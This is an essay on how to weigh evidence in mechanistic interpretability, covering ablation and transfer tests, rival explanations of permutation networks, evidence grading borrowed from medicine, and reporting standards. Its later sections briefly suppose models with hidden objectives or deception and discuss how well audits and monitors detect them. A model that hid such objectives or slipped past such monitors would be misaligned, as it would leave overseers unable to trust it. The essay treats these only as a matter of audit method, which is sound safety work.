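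The transfer test needs controls because an activation holds much more than the computation the prompt asks for. In one control, the source and target prompts ask for the same computation in different contexts. If the source's answer rises as much here as in the main test, the copied activation is carrying the source prompt's general content. In another control, the prompts ask for different computations that have the same answer. Quirke also counted a transfer as successful only if it changed which answer the model ranked first.

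On clock-time questions in Qwen, ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, which cuts a probability to about 15% of its original value. The largest fall on any other type of question was 0.486 nats. For the leading head, restoring the activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. This suggests that the head acts while the model processes the question.

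But copying the head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209, compared with 1.338 in the same-computation control. Even impossible answers and ones in the wrong format became more likely. The head therefore carried general information about the source prompt, with no sign of a separate instruction to add. This is less surprising because the head is in the first layer. The residual stream there holds little besides the individual words, so the head could hardly have read a computation that the model had already worked out.

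Other heads that passed the first three tests also failed the fourth:

| Model and questions | Head | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in log-probability of the source's answer | Why the transfer failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | The control rose by 1.338 |
| Llama, odd or even etc. | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
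| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Wrong direction, very small |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | The controls moved about as much |

The first three tests provide weaker evidence than they appear to, even together. Random heads from the same layers were about as decodable as the selected ones, so decodability gave no reason to single out the selected heads. Qwen's head 23.12 seemed necessary mainly for arithmetic when measured by log-probability. But when Quirke counted wrong answers, ablating the head caused errors on 9.2% of arithmetic questions and up to 10.0% of questions of other types. Restoring the head at the answer's tokens undid all the damage, so it probably helps the model produce answers in general.

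### Limits of the negative result

A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a portable instruction when there is one. Quirke ran two positive controls to check that it can. In Qwen, he added a function vector for comparing numbers to prompts that did not specify which comparison to make. The success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800, so this kind of intervention can supply a missing instruction. The same vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

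The transfer tests on heads had to override an explicit instruction, which is the harder task. For this, three small two-layer transformers were trained to add and subtract, each from a different random seed. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the instruction compactly in its residual stream. In that network, adding the instruction's direction raised the rate of switched answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random direction of the same length. The other two could not be used to test the method because they had no compact instruction to find.

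Neither control shows that the method would detect an instruction that an attention head carries in a large model when the prompt asks for something else. Quirke therefore doesn't claim that portable instructions are absent. He ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions per type. He doesn't report complete confidence intervals. He also tested only heads, so MLPs or larger groups of components could carry the instruction.

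A further experiment with Qwen tested for the instruction in the residual stream instead of in single heads. In problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$, a probe easily distinguished plus from minus as the inner operation. Adding the corresponding direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, so the true success rate is below about 11% with 95% confidence. The result was the same for $(a \pm b) + c$. In the multiplication problems, though, the edit barely affected the output one way, so that half of the result is weak evidence.

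Transfer between prompts has succeeded in some models, as with the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small and the "California" features in Haiku, so Quirke's test is hard but possible to pass. A modest claim, such as that Qwen needs this head to answer questions about clock times, requires only the ablation and its controls. The stronger claim that the head signals addition to the rest of the model requires a successful transfer.

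### Two explanations of the same small network

Several kinds of evidence can also agree on an incomplete explanation. The best-known example concerns networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging a list, and there are 120 permutations of five items. Each network receives two of them, $a$ and $b$, and has to output $ab$, the single permutation equivalent to carrying out one after the other. It has one hidden layer and only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can check everything it does.

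Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent every permutation $g$ by a matrix $\rho(g)$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations, $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. According to their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

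$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the three permutations together leave every item in place, which happens when $c = ab$.

Four lines of evidence supported this account in the network they studied most closely:

- **Logits.** Two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 logits. One came from a set of 4×4 matrices called the standard representation, and the other from the sign representation, which only records whether a permutation takes an odd or even number of swaps.
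- **Embeddings.** The same two representations accounted for almost all of the weights that read the inputs.
- **Neurons.** The researchers recovered the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer almost exactly.
- **Ablation.** Removing the $\rho(ab)$ part of the standard representation from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random (4.79). Removing the parts that the theory treats as irrelevant did no harm.

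In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They noticed that each neuron's input takes only a few distinct values. The neuron responds to a coset, which here is a set of permutations that share a property, such as moving the fifth item to first place.

Suppose the first permutation moves the item in place 5 to place $k$, and the second moves the item in place $m$ to place 1. One neuron adds a number that depends on $k$ (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4) to a number that depends on $m$ (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). The sum is zero exactly when $k = m$, which is when the combined permutation moves the item in place 5 to place 1. ReLU turns negative sums into zero as well, so a partner neuron has the signs reversed to detect them. Both neurons output zero if the combined permutation makes this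 move, and one of them outputs a positive number if it doesn't. There are 25 such moves, and knowing which ones occur identifies the permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested this with ablations and with interventions designed to break particular parts of the mechanism. They averaged the results over 128 networks.

| Change to the network | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99 |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1 |
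| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0 |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100 |

These results all fit the coset account. Replacing ReLU even reduced the loss, as expected if each neuron only needs to distinguish zero from everything else. Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication in the network except in the simple case of the sign representation.

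The coset account also explains why the earlier evidence looked so convincing. It scores an answer $c$ by how many cosets $c$ shares with $ab$. In the five-item example, this is the number of items that $c$ and $ab$ send to the same place. The trace in the standard representation is that number minus one. Even a close match between the logits and the matrix theory therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts.

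### How a third account reconciled them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had both described the individual neurons correctly, but neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai's team did not work out how ReLU could multiply matrices. The account from Stander's team allows many choices of numbers that cancel in the right cases, including some that would make a network perform badly.

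The missing piece was a small set of vectors. The matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions just as the permutations rearrange five items. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, $b$ and $b'$, together with a vector $a$ that is the same for every pair. If $x$ and $y$ are now the two input permutations, the neuron computes, up to scaling,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a - a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\big).$$

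Both earlier findings follow from this formula. The term $b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(x)$, the pattern Chughtai and colleagues saw. It also depends only on which of the five vectors the permutation turns into $b$, so it takes at most five values, the pattern Stander and colleagues saw. Wu and colleagues prove that a function with both properties must have this form.

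The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one that also uses 4×4 matrices. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the standard representation takes 25 neurons and the other takes 100.

The two teams used the same architecture and task, and disagreed mainly about what the patterns in the weights meant. Shared experimental standards alone might therefore not have prevented the dispute, which Lan and colleagues blame on differences in method.

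### Proofs as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by using each one to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculated the margin by which its right answer beats the best wrong one. They then calculated a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must also be right, so its accuracy is at least the share of inputs that pass this test. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because it only makes the gap between the two networks larger. The calculation also has to be faster than trying every input, or the explanation would add nothing.

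| Method, on 100 networks | Mean guaranteed accuracy (%) | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100 | 2.20 |
| Vector-set explanation | 50.4 | 0.75 |
| Coset explanation | 0 | not reported |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. In 45 networks, the researchers found specific departures from their explanation, such as missing pairs of vectors. In the remaining 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Their explanation is therefore incomplete too, but they could tell from the proofs which networks it does not cover. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described, so checking for those properties would not have identified the exceptions.

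A guarantee of zero doesn't refute an explanation. The coset account is partly right, but it scored zero on every network because it leaves too much unspecified for a proof, and the researchers had to assume the worst about the missing details.

A later study repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network known not to fit the coset account, and the results went in the same direction as before. The success of the original interventions is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although their failure could have counted against it.

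## Combining the evidence and weighing each claim

Strong claims about a model need more evidence than modest ones, so it helps to separate the claims in an interpretability report before weighing them. One well-controlled experiment can be enough for a modest claim, but a strong claim may still be doubtful after five. For each of seven common claims, the table gives the least evidence that would justify it and what would defeat it.

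| Claim | Least evidence that earns it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is readable from this layer | A simple probe beats guessing and a suitable baseline on prompts from sources it was not trained on | The score falls to chance on prompts that remove a confound, such as the layout of test questions |
| The head attends here | The average attention weight over a stated set of prompts is well above uniform attention | The pattern disappears on other prompts of the same kind |
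| The component matters | Ablating or patching it changes the output more than doing the same to comparable components | The effect disappears with another reasonable metric or replacement value |
| The circuit is enough | With everything else ablated, the circuit gives the model's answers on individual new prompts | It gives different answers, or it works only because of components the analysts left intact |
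| This is the algorithm | Changing an intermediate step changes the output as the algorithm predicts, in cases where rival algorithms predict something else | A rival explains the same results, or a predicted change does not occur |
| It holds on new inputs | The original test gives a similar result on kinds of input that played no part in developing the claim | The test fails on inputs that the claim is meant to cover |
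| No sign of X was found | The search has a measured detection rate on known cases of X | The search misses most known cases, or real cases are much harder to find than the known ones |

The last claim is literally true whenever a search finds nothing. The evidence in that row is for the further conclusion that X is probably absent.

A result that refutes one claim can still be consistent with a weaker one. The attention heads in Quirke's study failed to carry an instruction from one prompt to another, but ablating them still did damage. The claim about an algorithm is the hardest to establish. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Analysts who stop after the second step have an untested hypothesis about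 the algorithm, however detailed it is.

Joshi and colleagues measured how often the wording of published claims goes beyond the evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and used a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to place each experiment and each claim on one of the three rungs of causal questions. In 53.5% of cases, readers could place the wording on a higher rung than the experiment. The figure falls to 47% if phrases such as "the circuit" count as naming conventions. The average was 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers. These figures cover only the wording, so the findings themselves may be sound.

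### Counting results and looking for the weakest link

Suppose analysts claim that a model recognises when it is being tested, and their evidence comes from a probe, a patching experiment and a steering experiment. The simplest way to combine the results is to count how many support the claim.

Lan and colleagues built a small tool that counts this way, asking a language model whether a written explanation of a circuit contains evidence for each of ten items, such as necessity and robustness on held-out data. A toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit passed eight. It lacked evidence of repeating the analysis with other random seeds and of exploring ties, where the search could equally well have removed a different component. A checklist like this is quick and easy to repeat, and it shows which checks are missing.

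The total score is much less informative than the list of checks. Both missing checks concern whether other circuits fit equally well, so a score of eight out of ten doesn't support a claim to have found "the" minimal circuit. The tool also evaluates only the explanation, so a confident description of a badly run ablation might pass.

Counting is even less reliable when unfavourable results are missing. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and journals published only 14 of those, 11 of them as positive. Someone counting published trials would find 48 of 51 (94%) positive, whereas the FDA judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive. An analyst who tries ten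 steering vectors and reports only the three that worked creates the same distortion.

The opposite approach is to rate a claim by the weakest part of its support. Lan and colleagues give the example of an imagined audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. Researchers used activation patching to identify the components that flag urgent cases. The auditors reproduce the main results and find the corrupted prompts realistic. But the researchers measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have a negligible or even negative effect. The auditors reject the central claim, although the rest of the design was sound.

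When a conclusion depends on every step of an argument, the argument can't be stronger than its least certain step, and it may be a good deal weaker. Suppose the conclusion requires a valid metric, realistic prompts and a correct patch. If each of these conditions has an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance that all three are met is $0.8^3$, or about 51%.

But separate experiments often support a claim independently. A confounded probe doesn't weaken a sound patching experiment, so rating the pair by the weaker result would discard good evidence. It would also give analysts a reason to leave weaker results out of the report.

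### Grading evidence as medicine does

Medical reviewers often have to combine many trials of uneven quality. They can use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate how certain they can be about each outcome of a treatment. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024).

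GRADE rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies usually starts at low because treated and untreated patients may differ in other ways. Reviewers then consider five reasons for lowering the rating and three for raising it. Each reason for lowering it usually lowers the rating by one level, or by two if the problem is very serious. The last column of the table lists suggested counterparts in interpretability, which GRADE doesn't cover.

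| Reason | In medicine | Possible counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Lower: risk of bias | The design could distort the result, for example because patients know which treatment they are getting | Positive and negative prompts also differ in layout |
| Lower: inconsistency | Studies give very different results for no known reason | The circuit changes when analysts resample the prompts |
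| Lower: indirectness | The patients, treatment or outcome differ from those in question | The experiment used a smaller model or a planted behaviour |
| Lower: imprecision | There were too few patients or events | There were only 25 prompts |
| Lower: publication bias | Researchers have probably left unfavourable results unpublished | The report shows only the prompts on which the method worked |
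| Raise: large effect | The treatment at least doubles or halves a risk | A patch changes nearly every answer |
| Raise: dose–response | Larger doses have larger effects | Behaviour shifts steadily with the strength of steering |
| Raise: opposing bias | The likely biases would have hidden the effect | Backup heads would have reduced the effect of an ablation |

By analogy, evidence from a controlled intervention would start at high for a causal claim, and a probe's would start at low. A probe's evidence could start at high for the claim that information is readable, because a probe is the right experiment for that claim. Suppose analysts ablate a head and conclude that a commercial model needs it to refuse harmful requests. Their evidence starts at high. It drops to moderate if they used only 25 prompts, and to low if they ran the experiment on a smaller model from the same family. A reader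 who disagrees with the final rating can see which step to dispute.

GRADE also has a rule for combining strong and weak studies. If studies at high risk of bias dominate, Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to use all the results and normally lower the rating. If the better studies carry at least 35–45% of the weight, reviewers compare the two groups. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the estimated reduction in hospital stay was 1.0 day in the better studies and 4.4 days in the weaker ones. The reviewers used only the better studies and did not lower the rating. When the two groups agree, reviewers can use all the studies without lowering the rating.

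This rule would suit several ablation studies of the same circuit. It is harder to apply to a probe and a patching experiment, because an AUROC and a change in logits have no common scale.

Two of the reasons for raising certainty also transfer poorly to interpretability. One is a large effect, which in medicine means a risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5. A ratio above 5 or below 0.2 can raise the rating by two levels. Guyatt and colleagues justify these thresholds with modelling studies showing that a confounder is unlikely to produce such large ratios. That reasoning doesn't apply to patching experiments, where a large effect may come from a dormant route.

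A dose–response relationship can mislead in both epidemiology and interpretability. In several studies, the risk of pancreatic cancer rose with coffee consumption because heavier smokers drank more coffee, and smoking raised the risk. Similarly, turning up a steering direction that mixes honesty with formality could make answers steadily more honest, even though the direction doesn't represent honesty alone.

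Critics of GRADE point to how much it leaves to judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe three reviews that set different thresholds for calling a study biased overall: one flaw, two flaws out of seven, and three out of eight. They also report low agreement between people who use RoB 2, a standard tool for judging bias in trials. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt (2025) presents a simplified version in response to guidance that had become outdated and poorly organised over 20 years. In a letter in The BMJ's *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader objects that people often use the system to lend credibility to flawed studies. A grade on an interpretability finding could be misused in the same way, so it should always come with the reasons for it.

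### Scoring claims with numbers

Lan and colleagues propose giving claims numerical scores. In their system, each claim links to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on, down to a particular plot if necessary. If someone shows that an assumption is false, the system lowers the score of every claim that depends on it and alerts the people who follow those claims.

They suggest a method called Probabilistic Soft Logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and connects statements by weighted rules. For a rule of the form "if $A$ and $B$, then $C$" with weight $w$, the program adds a penalty when $C$ is less true than the rule requires:

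$$\text{penalty} = w \cdot \max(0,\; A + B - 1 - C).$$

One example is the claim that a circuit is minimal, meaning that it contains no unnecessary connections. The inputs include how much performance drops when analysts remove each connection. One rule might be that a connection is removable if it belongs to the circuit and removing it does little harm. Suppose "it belongs to the circuit" has a degree of truth of 1, "removing it does little harm" has 0.9, and "it is removable" currently has 0.6. The penalty is then $0.3w$, where $w$ is the rule's weight. The program looks for the unknown values that minimize the total penalty, and converts the circuit's minimality score into a grade from A to E.

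Scoring claims this way mainly helps by making people state what a claim depends on, so they can disagree about a specific link or weight instead of the claim in general. But Lan and colleagues don't report scores for any real study, so nobody can yet tell whether claims with high scores hold up more often. They intend the scores as suggestions for people to verify. The scores are degrees of truth, which are easy to misread as probabilities. A minimality score of 0.9 means that the circuit is close to minimal, not that it is very likely to be minimal.

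### When results share an error

Ordinary probabilities make it easier to see how much a second or third result adds. The following example uses invented numbers as an illustration.

Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 20% chance of being true before seeing any results, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A result's likelihood ratio is the probability of getting it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. An experiment that succeeds for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a ratio of 4. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the odds by the ratio for each independent result. With three such results,

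$$0.25 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 16, \qquad \frac{16}{1 + 16} \approx 94\%.$$

This calculation assumes that the results could agree only because the claim is true or by separate accidents. If the probe, the patching experiment and the steering experiment all used the same prompts, one confound could produce all three results, as smoking did in the coffee studies. After one success, the analyst should expect the next experiment to succeed even if the claim is false. If its chance of success is now 91% for a true claim and 70% for a false one, its likelihood ratio is only 1.3. With the same ratio for the third result,

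$$0.25 \times 4 \times 1.3 \times 1.3 = 1.69, \qquad \frac{1.69}{1 + 1.69} \approx 63\%.$$

The first result alone would have given 50%, so the other two added 13 percentage points. The analyst would need nine more results with a ratio of 1.3 to reach 94%. Running the third experiment on a new set of prompts would be far more efficient. If that restored its full ratio of 4, the probability would rise to 84%.

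Analysts have to guess how much the results overlap, but they can calculate the combined result for several guesses and report the range. They can also list what the experiments share, such as prompts, labels, a transcoder or the language model that scored the answers.

Shared error may have affected the study of claim wording by Joshi and colleagues. Seven language models classified the 186 claims independently and agreed moderately well (0.56 for the wording, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The researchers warn that the models may agree because they share biases, since all of them had learned from text that includes interpretability papers.

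### What it means to find nothing

The same rule applies to a search that finds nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. They first try their search on models in which colleagues have planted such an objective, and it catches 60% of them. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of models without one. The search then finds nothing in the model they are auditing. The probability that the model has a hidden objective anyway is

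$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.040}{0.895} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The search roughly halved the probability that the model has a hidden objective. This is useful, but it is a much smaller reduction than readers may assume when they see "no hidden objective found". The size of the reduction depends mostly on the detection rate. A search that caught only 20% of planted cases would leave a probability of 8.6%, and one that caught 95% would leave 0.6%.

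The 60% detection rate is an estimate. If it comes from 12 successes on 20 models with planted objectives, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, and the remaining probability ranges from about 7% at the lower detection rate to 2% at the higher one. Planted objectives may also be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. If the search would find only 30% of those, the remaining probability is 7.6%.

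A second search helps if it can find what the first one missed. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were fully independent, it would lower the probability to 1.9%. Running the same method on the same prompts again would leave the probability at about 4.5%.

Medical reviewers can sometimes be more confident than model auditors when they find nothing. In nine studies of compression stockings on long flights, none of the 2,821 passengers developed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Schünemann and colleagues note that certainty may be high in such a case if the researchers assessed the outcome appropriately. Auditors have no established test for a hidden objective, as doctors do for an embolism, so they have to measure their own detection rate before they can interpret a search that finds nothing.

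### Matching the evidence to the use

How certain a claim needs to be depends on how people will use it. The GRADE handbook therefore defines certainty in two ways. In a review of evidence, it is how sure one can be that an estimate is close to the true effect. In a guideline, it is how sure one can be that the estimate is good enough to support a recommendation.

If a company wants to use a feature that analysts have labelled "deception" to flag suspicious answers, it needs to know the error rate on realistic conversations. It doesn't need to know whether the model uses the feature, because a correlation with deceptive answers is enough while it lasts. The correlation may change, so the company should measure the error rate again whenever it updates the model or the model gains a new group of users.

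Researchers who claim that the feature causes the model to deceive people need more evidence than a low error rate. They have to show that changing the feature changes how much the model deceives, and that similar edits to other features don't have the same effect.

The feature stayed inactive in every test. How strong this is as evidence against deception depends on the tests' detection power, the share of real cases they would have caught. Suppose an official deciding on a release will accept at most a 1% chance of hidden deception. With the same 10% starting probability and 5% false-alarm rate as before, the tests would have to catch more than 91% of cases.

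*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) advises making strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. When certainty is low, recommendations should nearly always be conditional. For a model, a conditional recommendation might be a limited release with continued monitoring.

The intended use also determines how precisely analysts need to identify a direction in the activations. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no classifier works even if analysts have recovered only a linear mixture of the underlying directions, because its weights can be adjusted to compensate. For steering, analysts need to find the group of directions that belongs to the concept, but they don't have to separate the directions within it. To edit a single piece of knowledge, they must separate them, or the edit may change related knowledge too.

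### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers think interpretability should give less weight to explanation and more to practical results. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version of this view from Nanda and others (2025), who recommend choosing test tasks on which success would bring progress towards an ultimate goal. Nanda and others would judge a method by its results on those tasks instead of by internal measures, such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs an activation.

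There is a good case for judging interpretability findings by their practical use. Internal measures can give impressive results even on random networks, and some methods have worked without a full explanation. For example, chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts researchers extracted from a neural network. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding partly as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other goals.

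Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the ultimate goal, and that it often doesn't. Edits to a model's knowledge have failed when someone paraphrased the question, and probes have failed on new kinds of data. They argue that a good test task must rule out explanations that fit success on the task but would lead to failure later, and that requiring this already means requiring causal evidence. Lan and colleagues add that "it works" needs a definition. If a steering method did well on a benchmark but badly in use, the benchmark missed something, and researchers should test the method on benchmarks closer to real conditions.

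A tool is worth having even if nobody can explain how it works, as long as people can measure its usefulness under the conditions of use. One example is a toxicity monitor with a known error rate on real messages. But when the behaviour is rare or concealed, there may be no confirmed real cases to test on. Analysts then have to argue that success on planted cases will carry over to real ones, and evidence about the mechanism can support that argument.

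With one causal method that Joshi and colleagues recommend, analysts can recover sentiment as a separate direction only if their data include changes in sentiment without changes in topic. The researchers also acknowledge that recovering a feature uniquely doesn't establish that the model computes with it, so analysts still need an intervention to show that.

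## What a standard report should contain

Readers can weigh a claim only if they know what the analysts measured, what they compared it with and what they assumed. Interpretability papers often leave the assumptions out. The field has no widely accepted reporting standard, according to Lan and colleagues, but several groups have proposed parts of one.

### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu checked how often papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions a causal claim depends on. They began with ten papers, hand-picked to cover circuits, autoencoders, probing and attempts to match a network to an algorithm. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. The other four stated none.

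They also looked for papers that use a validation metric in place of an assumption. For example, a paper might give a circuit's faithfulness score as support for a causal claim without explaining why a high score would establish that claim. Five of the ten papers did this outright and three did it in part. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, were mainly critiques of existing methods.

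In a second audit, two people coded each of 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. They found that 19 papers used a metric in place of an assumption under a strict rule for settling disagreements, and 26 did under a looser one. The 19 included all six papers on autoencoders but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that well-known warnings about patching have made researchers in that area more careful.

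The zero in the second audit means very little, because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area, and could not see its sections. The evidence on this point therefore comes from the first ten papers, which only one person coded.

The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same answer on whether a paper discloses its assumptions for 57% of papers, an agreement score of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.43 on the use of metrics in place of assumptions. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could also mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts are the wrong place to look.

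A paper can also test an assumption without calling it one. The audit records no test in the indirect-object paper that could have shown its assumptions to be false. But Lin and Liu list one of those assumptions as the circuit including every route to the answer, and Wang and colleagues checked this with their completeness test. They reported that the circuit failed the hardest version. The literature does have a gap, but it is probably smaller than a count of missing sections suggests.

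### The five-part disclosure rule

Lin and Liu propose that a paper should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim in the abstract, for example activation patching under stated conditions.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one and the evidence for it.
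4. For each core assumption, provide a test that could refute it, an analysis of how the results change if it is false, or a description of the finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

The rule applies only to papers that use causal language. Lin and Liu list the assumptions that common methods leave untested:

| Method | Evidence that papers usually give | Assumption left untested |
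|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A change in the logit difference | The effect didn't travel through a dormant or parallel route |
| Steering with an autoencoder feature | A change in behaviour | The autoencoder's features are the model's own, and they don't divide into simpler ones |
| Matching a network to an algorithm | The network and the algorithm respond alike to swapped values | The search found a real match and didn't create a spurious one |
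| Ablating what a probe detects | Damage to the model's performance | The property sits in a small part of the activations, and the ablation removed all of it |

Under this rule, the indirect-object paper would list three numbered assumptions: the circuit includes every route to the answer, patching opens no other route, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Stating these assumptions would let readers debate them. On the second, for example, Lin and Liu cite Makelov and colleagues' warning about dormant routes. That warning mainly concerns patches to a single direction within an activation, but Wang and colleagues patched the whole output of each head. The assumption may therefore be safer here than Lin and Liu imply.

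### Guidelines that researchers can revise

Lin and Liu's rule covers what authors write when they publish. Lan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, are more concerned with checks made after publication. They argue that much useful checking is done in forum comments, private messages and unpublished experiments, where later readers will not find it.

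One of their examples concerns the indirect-object circuit. A researcher retested it with causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable, and reported the results in a comment on the forum LessWrong. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, far less than one would expect from the published faithfulness score. The researcher was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who reads only the paper would not learn of this result.

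Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of a single plot. Researchers could also use it to propose guidelines and debate them with evidence. For example, if someone proposes that every circuit paper should run a certain test, others could post experiments that reveal a flaw in it. Professional auditors could later consult the debate when choosing their own standards.

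The platform would also host their system for linking each claim to the evidence behind it. Researchers may disagree about what a claim depends on, so each could keep their own map of the links.

Their sample guidelines include evaluating a method on random or complete sets of examples without leaving out failures, retraining an autoencoder to see whether the same features return, and checking that changes outside a circuit affect the behaviour less than changes inside it. They treat a claim that rests on striking pictures or human ratings as a warning sign.

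They also outline a ten-step audit for activation patching. Auditors define the behaviour, collect the model version, code, prompts and random seeds, and check that the corrupted prompts are realistic. After reproducing some of the results, they vary the metric, the corruption and the prompts to see which conclusions still hold.

Lan and colleagues present all this as a starting point. They write that they aim to argue for an auditing system, not to set specific guidelines, and the platform does not yet have a community of users. They also advise against trusting any audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

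### Precedents in biology and AI

Lan and colleagues cite MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment) as a precedent. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. The standard, published in 2001, specifies the minimum that researchers must report so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare their results. A similar standard is needed for interpretability experiments that score thousands of heads or features.

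The closest precedent in AI is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It describes a model's training data, intended uses, ethical considerations and test results. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) criticises model cards and similar documents for taking too long to write, being too technical for many readers and being hard to find.

One proposed format is a short table of test results that developers display wherever people can get the model. Developers choose which tests to run, but for each one they state the ability it measures, the metric and how they prompted the model. The sample table for OLMo 2, an open language model, lists nine tests of ability, and six of them have only "N.A." in the column for results without worked examples in the prompt. These entries make the gaps obvious, which is a good reason for an interpretability report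 to keep a row for evidence that nobody collected.

Regulators have said less about what developers should report on a model's internals. Lan and colleagues describe Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires certain AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. They also describe a 2023 circular from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which required lenders who refuse credit because of someone's spending to identify the specific behaviour that led to the refusal. Both documents specify an outcome but not a method, so neither clearly calls for an interpretability report.

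### Twelve items and the reasons for them

The table combines these proposals into one list. The last column gives each item's source, or "addition" if none of these works proposes it in this form.

| Item | What to state | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | The exact version of the weights and tokenizer | Lan and colleagues |
| Access | Whether the analysts had outputs, activations, gradients or weights, and for how long | Addition |
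| Behaviour and metric | A definition of the behaviour, the metric's formula and its raw values | Lan and colleagues |
| Prompts | Examples, the number of prompts and how the analysts chose them | Lan and colleagues |
| Claims by type | Whether each claim is causal or associational | Lin and Liu; finer types are an addition |
| Methods and assumptions | The interventions, settings and numbered assumptions | Lin and Liu; Lan and colleagues; Méloux and colleagues |
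| Results | Effects with intervals, baselines and stability under resampling | Lan and colleagues; Méloux and colleagues |
| Failed searches | What the analysts looked for and did not find | Lan and colleagues; detection rates are an addition |
| Share unexplained | How much of the behaviour the explanation leaves out | Addition |
| Conflicts | Results from different methods that disagree | Addition |
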